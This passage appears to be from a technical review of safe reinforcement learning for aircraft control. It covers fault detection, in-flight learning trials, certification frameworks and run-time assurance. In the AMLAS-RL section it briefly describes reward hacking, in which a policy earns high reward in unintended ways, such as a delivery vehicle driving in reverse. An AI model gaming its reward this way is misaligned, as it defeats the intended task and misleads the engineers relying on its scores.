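Monitoring each raw TD error instead of the average could reduce the lag. The value function was trained on a healthy aircraft, so an unusually large error could indicate a fault within a single step. *DeepADMR* (2023), a paper on wireless network routing, similarly argues that TD error should stay small in conditions like those in training and grow when the next state or the reward is not as expected.

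*To Err is Robotic* (2024) uses a similar signal while a robot handles objects. If the estimated value of a state is higher than the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, the robot treats its current strategy as poor and tries another. For example, the estimate may be high because something looks like a handle, then drop when the robot ends up holding nothing. The method works only if the value estimate for the new state is reliable. A failed grasp may leave the robot in a familiar state, but an iced aircraft has ice in both states. Both value estimates can then be too high by similar amounts, and these errors largely cancel in the TD error.

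False alarms are another problem. Suppose normal TD errors follow a bell curve and the alarm sounds when one is more than three standard deviations from the average. About 0.27% of normal errors are that large, so at 50 decisions a second there would be a false alarm about every seven seconds. To reduce this to one in 1,000 hours, the designer would have to raise the threshold to about 5.8 standard deviations, which would miss smaller faults. Turbulence makes the threshold harder to choose. If it doubled the usual size of the errors, 13% of steps would exceed the original threshold, although nothing on the aircraft had failed.

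An alarm can instead add up the evidence from several steps. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, updates a total g with each new absolute error:

g ← max(0, g + |δ| − normal average − slack)

Suppose the average error is normally 1, the slack is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when g reaches 10. If a fault raises the average error to 2, g grows by about 0.5 a step, and the alarm sounds after about 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. If the fault raises the average only to 1.4, g tends to fall back to zero, and the alarm may never sound. This method reduces false alarms from isolated gusts, but long periods of turbulence can still cause them.

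Some detectors use the rewards without the value estimates. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) infers changes in the dynamics from the sequence of rewards, then compares the values of the same actions before and after. Its premise is that different dynamics lead to different trajectories under a fixed policy. But different trajectories can earn the same reward, as happens when the iced aircraft still tracks well.

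Domberg and Schildbach provide the closest evidence that a reward-based alarm can work. When they damaged a joint of a simulated walking figure, its reward dropped quickly and the error in predicted rewards rose. A simulated four-legged robot with weakened leg motors also lost enough reward to trigger detection quickly. Both faults made the machines stumble immediately. A raw TD alarm could likewise help detect a sudden fault that spoils tracking, but it would be poor at detecting ice or slow wear.

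### Delay, missed changes and false alarms

A detector can nearly always react sooner if its designer accepts more false alarms. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) formalizes the aim as minimizing the worst expected delay while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a more sensitive detector setting found changes earlier but gave many more alarms before anything had changed. In one of the paper's tests, the detector reacted in only one run out of three, long after the change.

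The most detailed comparison comes from Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They tested eight detectors on a simulated Moon lander with a frozen policy. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs and then scored 20 runs with each of nine faults, which began at step 166 of 500. A ranking score of 1 means that readings from faulty runs always exceeded normal ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For six of the faults, the detector with the best ranking score did as follows:

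| Fault | Ranking score | False-positive rate | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sticking actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Sudden change in dynamics | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradual change in dynamics | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed measurements | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Changed response to one action | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The false-positive rate is the share of normal readings above a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. The delay uses a different threshold, set from normal runs alone. A run with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, so the best-ranked detector missed the last fault in every run. At the X8's 50 decisions a second, 334 steps would be 6.7 seconds, about five times as long as the aircraft in the altitude example takes to cross the dangerous band.

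For the last four faults, the detector with the highest ranking score compared each new state with a learned model's predictions. It was slow because it raised an alarm only when the error exceeded the highest seen in a separate set of normal runs. A faster detector, based on recent patterns in the measurements, detected the sudden change in dynamics after 27 steps (ranking score 0.899) and the gradual change after 81 steps (0.799). Despite its lower score, it may be the better choice for a backup controller that must act in about a second.

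Small changes were especially hard to detect. The model-based detector's ranking score was 0.927 when the lander moved 2.2 times as far per step as it should have, but only 0.608 when it moved 15% too far. Across all nine faults, the model's prediction error averaged 0.874 and disagreement between networks averaged 0.720, which is consistent with the elevator example. CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than chance, although in theory it suits lasting changes. Mittag and colleagues did not test TD error, and they used one policy in one simulated environment.

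More complex detectors do not necessarily perform better. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only an average over each episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. Its detector matched or beat more complex ones on standard tests with about 600 times less computation. But an average over a whole episode is complete only when the episode ends, so a detector used in flight would need a shorter window, which would make its results noisier.

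Some methods guarantee a low false-alarm rate. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes a method that keeps a running score, which grows when recent data become distinguishable from older data. With the alarm threshold at 100, at most 1% of runs should produce false alarms in theory. Two of 300 simulated runs of an aircraft taxiing under unchanged conditions did. In a separate test, the method detected a moved camera in all 100 trials, after 22 steps on average. Even a 1% rate could be a nuisance in service, since an operator with 1,000 flights a day might get 10 false alarms daily if each flight counted as one run.

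An alarm is more useful if it also identifies the kind of change. A controller should rely less on its measurements after a sensor fault, but after icing the measurements may be correct and the model of the aircraft wrong. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) runs two monitors together to distinguish a degraded sensor from a new environment. In tests on runway images, the monitors identified the right cause every time and gave no false alarms.

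### Checking the model in flight

The most direct check is to predict the next measurements and compare the predictions with what happens. Unlike TD error, this can detect a change that has not yet affected the reward. Domberg and Schildbach's world model predicts 15 steps ahead, and an alarm sounds if the average error in the measurements or the rewards is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. When they moved the policy from simulation to the real car, the measurement error rose immediately and the reward fell soon afterwards. With the socks, the reward fell clearly while the average measurement error barely changed, so they monitor both measurements and rewards.

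A baseline that averages recent errors can miss slow changes. If ice builds up gradually, the average may rise along with the errors, so that no single error looks unusual. A designer could also keep a fixed baseline from the healthy aircraft, but this would give more false alarms when the weather changed.

Detection was much faster than recovery. After each alarm, the system retrained both the world model and the policy. The simulated walker needed about two minutes to regain most of its performance. The real car took about eight minutes to drive steadily and crashed during that time. One run with the four-legged robot never recovered. In an aircraft, an alarm would first have to stop exploration and switch to a backup controller that still worked after the change.

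The Delft hybrid already makes a check of this kind. IDHP continually estimates a simple linear model:

next change in state ≈ F × last change in state + G × last change in controls

G shows how strongly each control surface affects the aircraft. If the elevator lost 70% of its effect, the corresponding numbers in G should fall to about 30% of their old values. The model reacts quickly because each measurement loses 30% of its weight at every step, leaving less than 3% after a tenth of a second. This short memory also makes the estimate sensitive to noise, and Gavra and van Kampen describe poor robustness to sensor noise as a weakness of methods that identify the dynamics locally. Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen use the prediction error to update the model, but not as an alarm.

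Even an accurate local model describes the aircraft only near its current flight condition. At an angle of attack of 5°, an aircraft with iced wings may respond almost normally to the elevator, even though it will stall at an angle several degrees lower than normal. Extra drag might reveal the ice if the model includes thrust and airspeed, but it would not give the new stall angle. To find that angle, the aircraft would have to raise its nose and compare the lift with the prediction. This is exploration near the stall, so it needs a backup controller that still works with ice on the wings.

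## What has been learned in flight on real aircraft?

Learned controllers have flown on aircraft ranging from palm-sized drones to fighter jets, but very few have explored in flight. In most tests, the controller either used a policy trained beforehand or adapted to errors that arose in ordinary flying, so those tests did not directly test safe exploration.

| Aircraft | What the controller did in the air | Did it explore? |
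|---|---|---|
| X8 drone | Flew a policy trained in simulation | No |
| Stanford helicopters | Flew policies trained on a model, which engineers refitted between flights | Not deliberately |
| X-62A fighter | Flew agents trained in simulation, which engineers updated between flights | None reported |
| X-15 rocket aircraft | Adjusted its own control gains | No |
| NASA's F-15 | Adjusted a neural network during simulated failures | No |
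| Delft's Cessna Citation | Learned a model and a policy from nothing in each trial | Yes, with movements that engineers had scripted |
| Canyon drone | Trained a network behind a safety check | Yes, with random variation in its commands |

### Policies that stayed the same in the air

The best-known early flights used helicopters. In the early 2000s, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley recorded a few minutes of a human pilot flying a Yamaha R-50, an uncrewed helicopter over three metres long. They fitted a model to the recording, trained a policy on that model, and then used the policy to hold the real helicopter in a hover. Controllers later developed at Stanford flew flips and rolls.

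Pieter Abbeel and Ng of the Stanford group also addressed the danger of exploration, arguing in 2005 that a learner with a good demonstration to start from doesn't need to explore deliberately. It flies the policy that currently looks best, adds the recording to its data, refits the model and repeats. If the model is wrong in a way that matters, the flight data will show the error. They proved that the learner becomes nearly as good as its teacher after a limited number of attempts, but the proof doesn't rule out a crash during one of them. Someone must also be able to fly the manoeuvre first, which is a serious restriction for a controller meant to outperform existing pilots and autopilots.

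The X-62A is an F-16 modified for experiments at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme with the aircraft that used dogfighting as its test problem. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software into the X-62A in early December 2022 and made several flights within days. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023. Two pilots aboard monitored the aircraft and switched between agents, but never had to take over flying.

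*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements with a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but did not do so in any of the dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that the Secretary of the Air Force was aboard for another flight, on 3 May 2024, and that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

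The agents appear to have learned on the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory says developers trained them in simulation, updated them with flight data, and could fly the new versions within hours. It credits the aircraft's safety trip system with making such quick changes possible. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights tested a series of controllers.

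Even for a single controller, 21 flights without a takeover would be weak evidence of reliability. If each flight had a 13% chance of a takeover, there would still be about a 5% chance of completing all 21 without one. The officers in charge told Defense News that the purpose was to show they could test such agents safely, and declined to say how often the AI had won. The flights are good evidence that a fast aircraft with safety pilots can carry unproven software, but much weaker evidence about the software itself.

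### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA's network flew on a heavily modified F-15 alongside an ordinary controller. The controller compared the aircraft's response with a model of how it should respond. During flight, the network learned corrections from the difference, without exploring. It had no reward or value function, so this was adaptive control, not reinforcement learning.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 a neural network learned in real time while the flight control system simulated failures. One simulated failure made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of attack. Another froze one of the stabilators, the movable horizontal tail surfaces. NASA planned to run these tests within a limited part of the flight envelope, according to an agency fact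 sheet.

Bosworth, in a NASA presentation, reports that the network adjusted in the right direction and that real turbulence and sensor noise did not harm its learning. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The aircraft was also more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted, so the first simulated failure was milder than intended. This modelling error was harmless, but if the aircraft had been less stable than predicted, the same test would have been more dangerous than planned.

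Adapting to the frozen stabilator caused a different problem by making the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's mistimed corrections reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. Bosworth points to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the network's. Each was adjusting to an aircraft whose behavior the other kept changing. NASA redesigned the network to reduce the oscillation, and the new version performed significantly better in flight. A learned controller that shares control with a pilot could have the same problem, and a simulator would reproduce it only if its model of the pilot also adapted.

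### The X-15 accident

Self-adjusting flight control is much older than the F-15 tests. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, trace it to the X-15, a rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space. A control surface that has little effect in thin air becomes powerful lower down, so no single setting suits the whole flight. The third X-15 had a system that adjusted its gain, which is how strongly the surfaces respond to a given error. The system kept the gain as high as it could, using small, rapid oscillations to detect the limit.

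On 15 November 1967, an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls. Near the aircraft's peak altitude of about 81 km, its heading drifted. Adams then turned it further off course, apparently because he read a roll indicator as if it showed sideslip. The aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

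The aircraft came out of the spin at about 36 km, upside down and diving, but still with some chance of recovery. However, the adaptive system had begun a sustained oscillation in pitch. The oscillation prevented the system from lowering the gain as the air grew denser, so the pitching became more violent until the structure failed at about 19 km.

NASA's accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload. It did not blame the adaptive system for the spin, but the investigation linked the break-up to the system, whose oscillation prevented a recovery that might otherwise have been possible.

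The X-15 accident shows that an adaptation rule can work on many flights and then fail in a state that none of them had reached. The failure came when the pilot most needed the system. A designer who relies on adaptation to survive damage or loss of control therefore has to test it in those conditions, because flights in the middle of the envelope cannot show whether it will work there. The accident is not evidence against reinforcement learning, since the X-15's system did not explore or use a value function.

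### A business jet that learned from nothing

The fullest published record of learning in flight comes from Delft's Cessna Citation, the aircraft simulated in the DSAC tests. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes 36 trials by Delft and the German Aerospace Center, and calls them the first demonstration of an automatic flight control system learning online by reinforcement learning on an aircraft of this class.

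Each trial began without a model of the aircraft or a trained policy. For about 20 seconds, the computer moved a control surface through a scripted series of steps. The controller used the aircraft's response to estimate a simple linear model, like the one in Delft's later hybrid. As it then tracked commands, it estimated the future penalty for its errors (a value function with the sign reversed) and improved its policy. A small, regular wobble in its commands kept the data informative. After each trial, the team erased everything the controller had learned.

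The steps and the wobble were exploration because they were meant to reveal how the aircraft behaved. The engineers chose these movements in advance, without using TD error or any other measure of uncertainty. The trials therefore show that small scripted movements can provide enough data for learning, but they don't test the guided methods.

The conditions were also gentle. Every trial began in steady flight, at speeds of 91 to 106 m/s and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 m. The controller handled either pitch or roll, never both, and followed automatic rotation-rate commands. Its discount factor was only 0.4, so, like Delft's later hybrid, it could not predict a stall.

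| Campaign | Trials | Trials that missed the specification | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | First attempts at pitch and roll |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Continuous learning, with flaps or landing gear set before the trial |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Repeat trials, then moving flaps or landing gear during learning |

In the first ten trials, the controller learned and froze the model, then learned and froze the policy. Five of these trials failed. In two, the controller had estimated the elevator's effect with the wrong sign, so at first it moved the nose in the wrong direction and took the aircraft into an abnormal flight condition. In roll, the scripted aileron movements pushed the aircraft away from level flight before the controller had learned to correct it. The team then changed the movements and shortened the learning time, and in the next roll trial the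 controller froze its policy too early.

From the eleventh trial, the controller kept updating both the model and the policy, and only two of the remaining 26 trials failed. Continuous learning let it correct or work around early mistakes, but the team had also gained experience and improved its procedures, so the learning method alone may not explain the improvement. In the early trials, the controller froze its estimates seconds after making them, before anyone had assessed them, so those failures don't undermine the case for a frozen policy in service.

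The December campaign provides rare flight evidence about distribution shift. The controller coped when pilots lowered and raised the landing gear during learning. It also coped in all three trials in which they extended the flaps to 15° and retracted them, but it failed in both trials that went on to 40°. When the pilots set the flaps to 40° before the trial began, the controller met its specification with slight oscillations, so it could learn to fly with the flaps fully extended but could not adapt to the full change during a trial.

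Pilots aboard set the speed, flaps and landing gear. Engineers compared the model's predictions with the measured motion so they could intervene if the two diverged. The published results mark failed trials but do not include a count of takeovers. Konatala and colleagues list what they had not yet tested, including turbulence, engine failure and handling qualities for a human pilot. These are some of the conditions in which an adaptive controller would be most useful.

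### A drone in a narrowing canyon

The canyon flight comes closest to combining exploration in the air with the safe sets discussed earlier. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a Crazyflie 2.1, a very small quadrotor, between walls that gradually closed in. Air from the rotors bounced off the walls and pushed the drone about, more strongly as the gap narrowed. The simple model of the drone's motion did not include this effect.

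A neural network on a ground computer chose the thrust, roll and pitch. Each command was drawn at random from a bell curve that the network produced. Before the drone carried out an action, a safety check used reachability analysis to calculate every position the drone might reach over the next few steps. The action had to keep the drone clear of the walls and leave it able to return to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional controller chose the action, and the network was not trained for that step.

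Both parts of the check depend on the assumed size of the disturbances. As in the downdraught example, assuming the same worst case for the whole flight can rule out safe actions, and in a narrow space it may rule out nearly all of them.

Hadjiloizou and colleagues therefore let the drone estimate the disturbances as it flew. At each step, it subtracted the motion its model predicted from the motion that cameras in the laboratory measured. A second learner used recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the average disturbance over the next few steps and its standard deviation. The new bounds were

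predicted average ± 3 × predicted standard deviation

Suppose the designer's worst case is a speed change of 0.10 m/s per step in either direction. If the drone predicts an average change of 0.02 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s, the bounds become −0.01 to 0.05 m/s. This range is less than a third as wide, so more actions pass the check. If the air becomes rougher, the bounds widen again.

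The researchers made five flights with the learned bounds and five with fixed worst-case bounds. For each 2 cm square of the canyon, they calculated the share of actions that passed the check. This share averaged 63.1% with the learned bounds and 24.99% with the fixed ones. With the fixed bounds, the conventional controller took over for a long, unbroken stretch in and just beyond the narrowest part of the canyon. With the learned bounds, it intervened briefly and in scattered places, so the network had more chances to train where the air was roughest.

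These percentages measure how permissive the check was, not how safe the flights were, since a check that accepted every action would score 100%. The paper does not report the number of collisions. Its abstract says the method does not compromise safety, but its conclusion says only that the method has the potential not to.

The bounds are also far from a guarantee by aviation standards. Even with perfect predictions and normally distributed disturbances, each quantity would exceed three standard deviations about once every seven seconds. Most such disturbances would do no harm because the drone would still have some margin, but the check does not cover the worst case. Hadjiloizou and colleagues add that the method does not handle a sudden push by a person.

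Another limit is that the network was trained to match the commands of the drone's existing conventional controller, so it had no way to discover a better one. The experiment shows that a safety check can become less restrictive during real flight while the network it checks is training. The researchers leave more capable learners, and any gain in performance, to future work.

### How test pilots expand an envelope

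Test pilots also explore, since nobody has yet flown a new aircraft at its limits. They begin at a speed and altitude where engineers trust their predictions, then move towards the limits in small steps, usually changing one condition at a time. At each test point, the pilot makes small control movements while engineers compare the aircraft's response with their predictions. The team goes to the next point only if the response matches the predictions and the trend leaves enough margin.

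Damping measures how quickly a vibration dies away after a disturbance. Suppose, for example, that it is 0.10 at 150 m/s, 0.08 at 160 m/s and 0.06 at 170 m/s. If the trend continues, it will be 0.04 at 180 m/s and zero at 200 m/s, where the vibration would no longer die away. If the team measures only 0.02 at 180 m/s, the aircraft is still intact but the prediction was wrong, so the pilot slows down and the engineers find out why before anyone flies faster.

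Several of the learning tests progressed in stages. The X-62A's agents flew defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose ones. On the Citation, the team tested model learning alone in flight, then added policy training and then full control. The canyon drone advanced in 10 cm steps, and in 5 cm steps once inside. It received its next target only after staying within 7.5 cm of the current one, with a speed error below 0.1 m/s, for half a second.

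Guided exploration resembles flight testing in some respects. A learner guided by controllability favours actions whose results match its expectations, much as a test team checks results against predictions when deciding whether to continue. But a learner that only avoids errors has no reason to explore further, whereas a test team treats a correct prediction as permission for the next step. Methods that gradually enlarge a safe set are closer to the pilots' practice. Some of these methods choose the action in the set with the most uncertain outcome, whereas a test team usually prefers the nearest useful point to the most informative one.

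Test teams and learning controllers differ most in how they can respond to a surprise. A test team can stop for a day or a month and use wind-tunnel data, inspections and physical reasoning to explain it. The X8's controller would have a fiftieth of a second before its next action, and a TD error would indicate only that something had differed from the controller's estimate. A learner can approximate the pilots' practice by returning to a smaller safe set after a surprise and letting the engineers decide whether to continue.

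Test hours and cleared test points count only for the controller that flew them. If the policy changes at 180 m/s, the pilot may have to repeat the points already cleared at lower speeds. A team could avoid this by freezing the policy during each set of test points and updating it only between flights, much as the X-62A's developers did with their agents.

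## How could a controller trained by exploration be approved?

Flight tests cover only some of the conditions a controller will meet in service, so an applicant needs other evidence that a frozen policy is safe. The applicant can provide assurance about the learning, including the reward, the training environment and the tests of the finished policy, or use run-time assurance, which allows for a policy that is sometimes wrong. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a review of 329 publications, which included work of both kinds but no unified framework.

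### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method for building a safety argument for a system trained by supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. At each of six stages, the developers collect evidence and link it to a safety claim. If the controller does not meet a requirement, they return to an earlier stage.

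The worked example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its load.

| Stage | What the developers produce | The vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned part | Limits on failed missions, time in unsafe zones and collisions |
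| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can train for | No change, because the learned controller has full control |
| 3. Data | Plans for training, internal tests and independent verification | 500 training episodes with objects placed at random |
| 4. Learning | A reward, a trained policy and a development log | A reward for approaching the goal, with penalties for danger |
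| 5. Verification | Results from a separate team | Failure in tests that began near the obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of errors | Not reached |

Stage 3 differs most from ordinary AMLAS because the developers have to plan how the learner will generate its own data. If they use a simulator, it must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating conditions. The example's training plan allowed 500 steps per episode to give the vehicle more time to explore, although the energy supply lasted only 250.

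A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, who therefore can't tune the policy to pass.

At stage 4, the developers penalised the vehicle 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision, so a collision carried the same penalty as 100 steps in a zone. Imrie and colleagues warn about reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way nobody intended. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load.

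### What the vehicle's tests establish

The verification team ran random tests and tests that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, then used that model to calculate the chance of each outcome.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | No more than 20 in a mission | No more than 10% |
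| Developers' test, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent random test, 500 trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Start near the obstacle, 250 trials | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Probability model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The policy passed every general test but failed to meet two requirements in tests that started near the obstacle. This is a good argument for independent, targeted tests, since the policy would have been approved on the basis of random tests alone.

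The passes are inconclusive because a success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The 57.6% result has a margin of about 6 points, so that failure could also be due to chance. An applicant would need to state these margins and require the lower end of the range to meet the target.

The time limit applies to each mission, but the researchers compared it with an average across missions. If 30% of missions spent 50 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15 steps, even though that 30% had broken the limit. Similarly, a pitch controller could have an acceptable average height loss despite a few fatal dives.

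The formal check also appears to contain a misprint. Its published definitions and requirements use opposite labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, the check requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the researchers ran the intended check. Still, a computer can correctly prove a formula that expresses the wrong requirement, so someone independent has to review the formulas as well as the results.

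AMLAS-RL is a useful way to organise evidence, but the example falls far short of aviation standards. If each mission lasted an hour, the example's collision limit would be 100 million times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. The vehicle also operated only in a simulator, so the example did not test whether evidence from simulation holds for a real machine. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot.

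### The Delft proposal

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes requirements specific to aviation. It sorts applications into four levels by how dangerous a failure would be and how much authority the system has, from level A for potentially catastrophic applications to level D for minor ones. Each level adds to the requirements of the levels below it. These levels resemble the assurance levels but are part of a research proposal.

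| Subject | Level D | What level A adds |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Show that it works in expected cases | Use a neural network only in tested combinations of state and action |
| Training environment | Declare that it fairly represents operation | Train in a safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, and test all ranges of disturbance |
| The machine it controls | Declare that the training version is a fair representation | Train with real data from that machine |
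| Actions | Show that no forbidden actions occur in the most common states | Rule out temporary "bad" states and plan what to do if an undesirable action occurs |
| Hazards | Declare that tests covered a fair number of cases | Test worst cases and predict future hazards |
| Updates | Declare that existing functions still work | Certify again after any change |

The proposal rates attitude control as highly safety-critical but gives it the lower of two autonomy ratings, defined as decision support. That rating does not suit a controller that moves the elevator 50 times a second. Applicants are to choose the higher level when in doubt, so an airliner's pitch controller would belong at level A.

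Some level A requirements would be hard to meet. The X8's policy receives 140 inputs, fourteen quantities from each of ten moments. Even if each input could take only two values, there would be about 10⁴² combinations, too many to test. Applicants would instead have to test regions of the flight envelope and argue that the policy behaves smoothly between the test points.

The ban on temporary "bad" states could also rule out useful behaviour. To recover from a stall, an aircraft has to lower its nose and lose height, which may look like a bad state. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that forbidding such states restricts exploration and may lead to a worse policy.

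Several requirements use phrases such as "fair representation" and "high level of fidelity" instead of numbers. The researchers describe the framework as a starting point and intend to try it on applications close to completion. Until then, it is mainly useful as a list of subjects an applicant should address.

### EASA's proposed Issue 03

EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance in June 2026, when it released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still described the document as a proposed issue in a conference paper for September. The guidance is not binding. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets the terms for separate work on binding rules, and it bases that work on Issue 02, which left out reinforcement learning.

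*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes EASA's general approach, which is to accept that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and to limit and manage the uncertainty instead. Developers define an operational design domain, the exact conditions the system must handle, and apply learning assurance to training scenarios as well as to data.

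In its September paper, EASA suggests questions that authorities should ask about any AI system. For a pitch controller trained by exploration, they could become:

- **Reward:** does every term serve the intended function, and could the policy score well while flying badly?
- **Training environment:** do the simulated gusts, weights, delays and faults match those in the declared domain?
- **Exploration:** which parts of that domain did the learner visit, and how did the designers limit its actions?
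- **Coverage:** do the tests include abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal flight?
- **Verification:** does the frozen policy meet its requirements on the aircraft's own computer?

These are applications of EASA's general questions, not requirements from Issue 03.

The blog post also describes a "net safety benefit", by which a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, so it would not help a pitch controller with full authority over an airliner.

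### Simulator errors and unforeseen states

The value of evidence about training depends on how accurately the training environment represents the aircraft. The X8 oscillated in flight because its first simulator was wrong, and a perfect record of the reward, the exploration and the test results would not have revealed the error. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing the simulator with flight data and training the controller on a range of plausible aircraft models. This works well in the middle of the flight envelope, where flight data are plentiful. Data are scarce near the stall, so the applicant may have to exclude that region from the operational design domain.

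No list of test conditions is complete either. An independent team can find cases the developers missed, as the vehicle example shows, but it can only test what it thinks of. Ribeiro and colleagues would therefore require safeguards at level A for states outside the tested range. Imrie and colleagues suggest that, if errors appear during deployment, developers could add an override that replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. Evidence about learning is therefore unlikely to be enough for a highly critical controller, and both proposals need some form of run-time assurance.

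### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Run-time assurance surrounds the learned controller with simpler parts that engineers can check by established methods. A monitor reads the aircraft's state and predicts whether a backup controller could still recover the aircraft. If so, the learned controller keeps flying; otherwise, a switch passes control to the backup.

ASTM International, a standards body, describes this arrangement in its F3269 standard. The first edition, from 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The standard calls the part that developers can't fully verify a "complex function". F3269 is a voluntary industry standard, so following it does not by itself earn approval.

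The monitor, the switch and the backup, along with the sensors and power supplies they depend on, must meet the assurance level required for the hazard, which would be level A for an unwanted dive in an airliner. If an authority accepted this protection as independent, it might allow a lower level for the learned controller. A lower level would matter because EASA initially plans to keep even supervised learning out of items at levels A and B.

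The arrangement also makes the evidence easier to collect. Suppose the learned controller gives a dangerous command no more than once in 100 flight hours, and the protection fails to stop no more than one such command in 10 million. The combined rate is

10⁻² × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Three hundred hours without a dangerous command would support the first figure with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gave 3 billion hours for the whole controller. Engineers would have to support the second through analysis and conventional assurance. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if the protection is no more likely to fail when the policy does, and ice could affect both at once.

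### Switching in time

For a pitch controller, suppose the wing stalls at an angle of attack of 15° and the designer sets a limit of 14°. The angle is rising at a rate of q degrees a second. The monitor, the switch and the elevator together need 0.1 seconds to respond, after which the backup can slow the rise by 30°/s every second. The monitor must switch before

angle of attack + 0.1q + q² ÷ 60 = 14°

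At 6° a second, the last two terms add up to 1.2°, so the backup has to take over by 12.8°. At 10° a second, they add up to about 2.7°, so it has to take over by 11.3°. A monitor that switched to the backup only at 14° would be too late in both cases.

The rule also depends on how well the elevator works. If a fault cut the elevator's effect to 30% of normal, the backup could slow the rise by only 9°/s every second. After a switch at 12.8°, the angle would climb another 2.6° to 15.4°, past the stall. The designer could assume the weak elevator from the start and switch at 11.4°. The aircraft would then survive the fault, but the backup would take over more often in normal flight, and the learned controller would lose part of the envelope where it was meant to be useful.

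The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control. If it did so as soon as the angle fell below the takeover point, the two controllers could alternate rapidly. A designer might require the angle to stay below 8° for two seconds before the monitor returns control.

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch to the backup. They simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a permitted area. The backup cut the thrust and opened a parachute, so the switch could be made only once per flight.

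The reward was −1 for leaving the permitted area and −α for opening the parachute. If the parachute always works and we ignore the discount, the learner should open it once the chance of leaving exceeds roughly α, which is 5% when α is 0.05. A more cautious designer could set α to one in a million, but the learner would then need a very large number of simulated flights to recognise risks that small.

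Ordinary random exploration does not work well for this task. Suppose the learner acts at random in 1% of steps and half of those actions open the parachute. The chance that the parachute stays closed for 1,000 steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the learner would almost never see a completed flight. Lazarus and colleagues therefore had to tune the exploration carefully.

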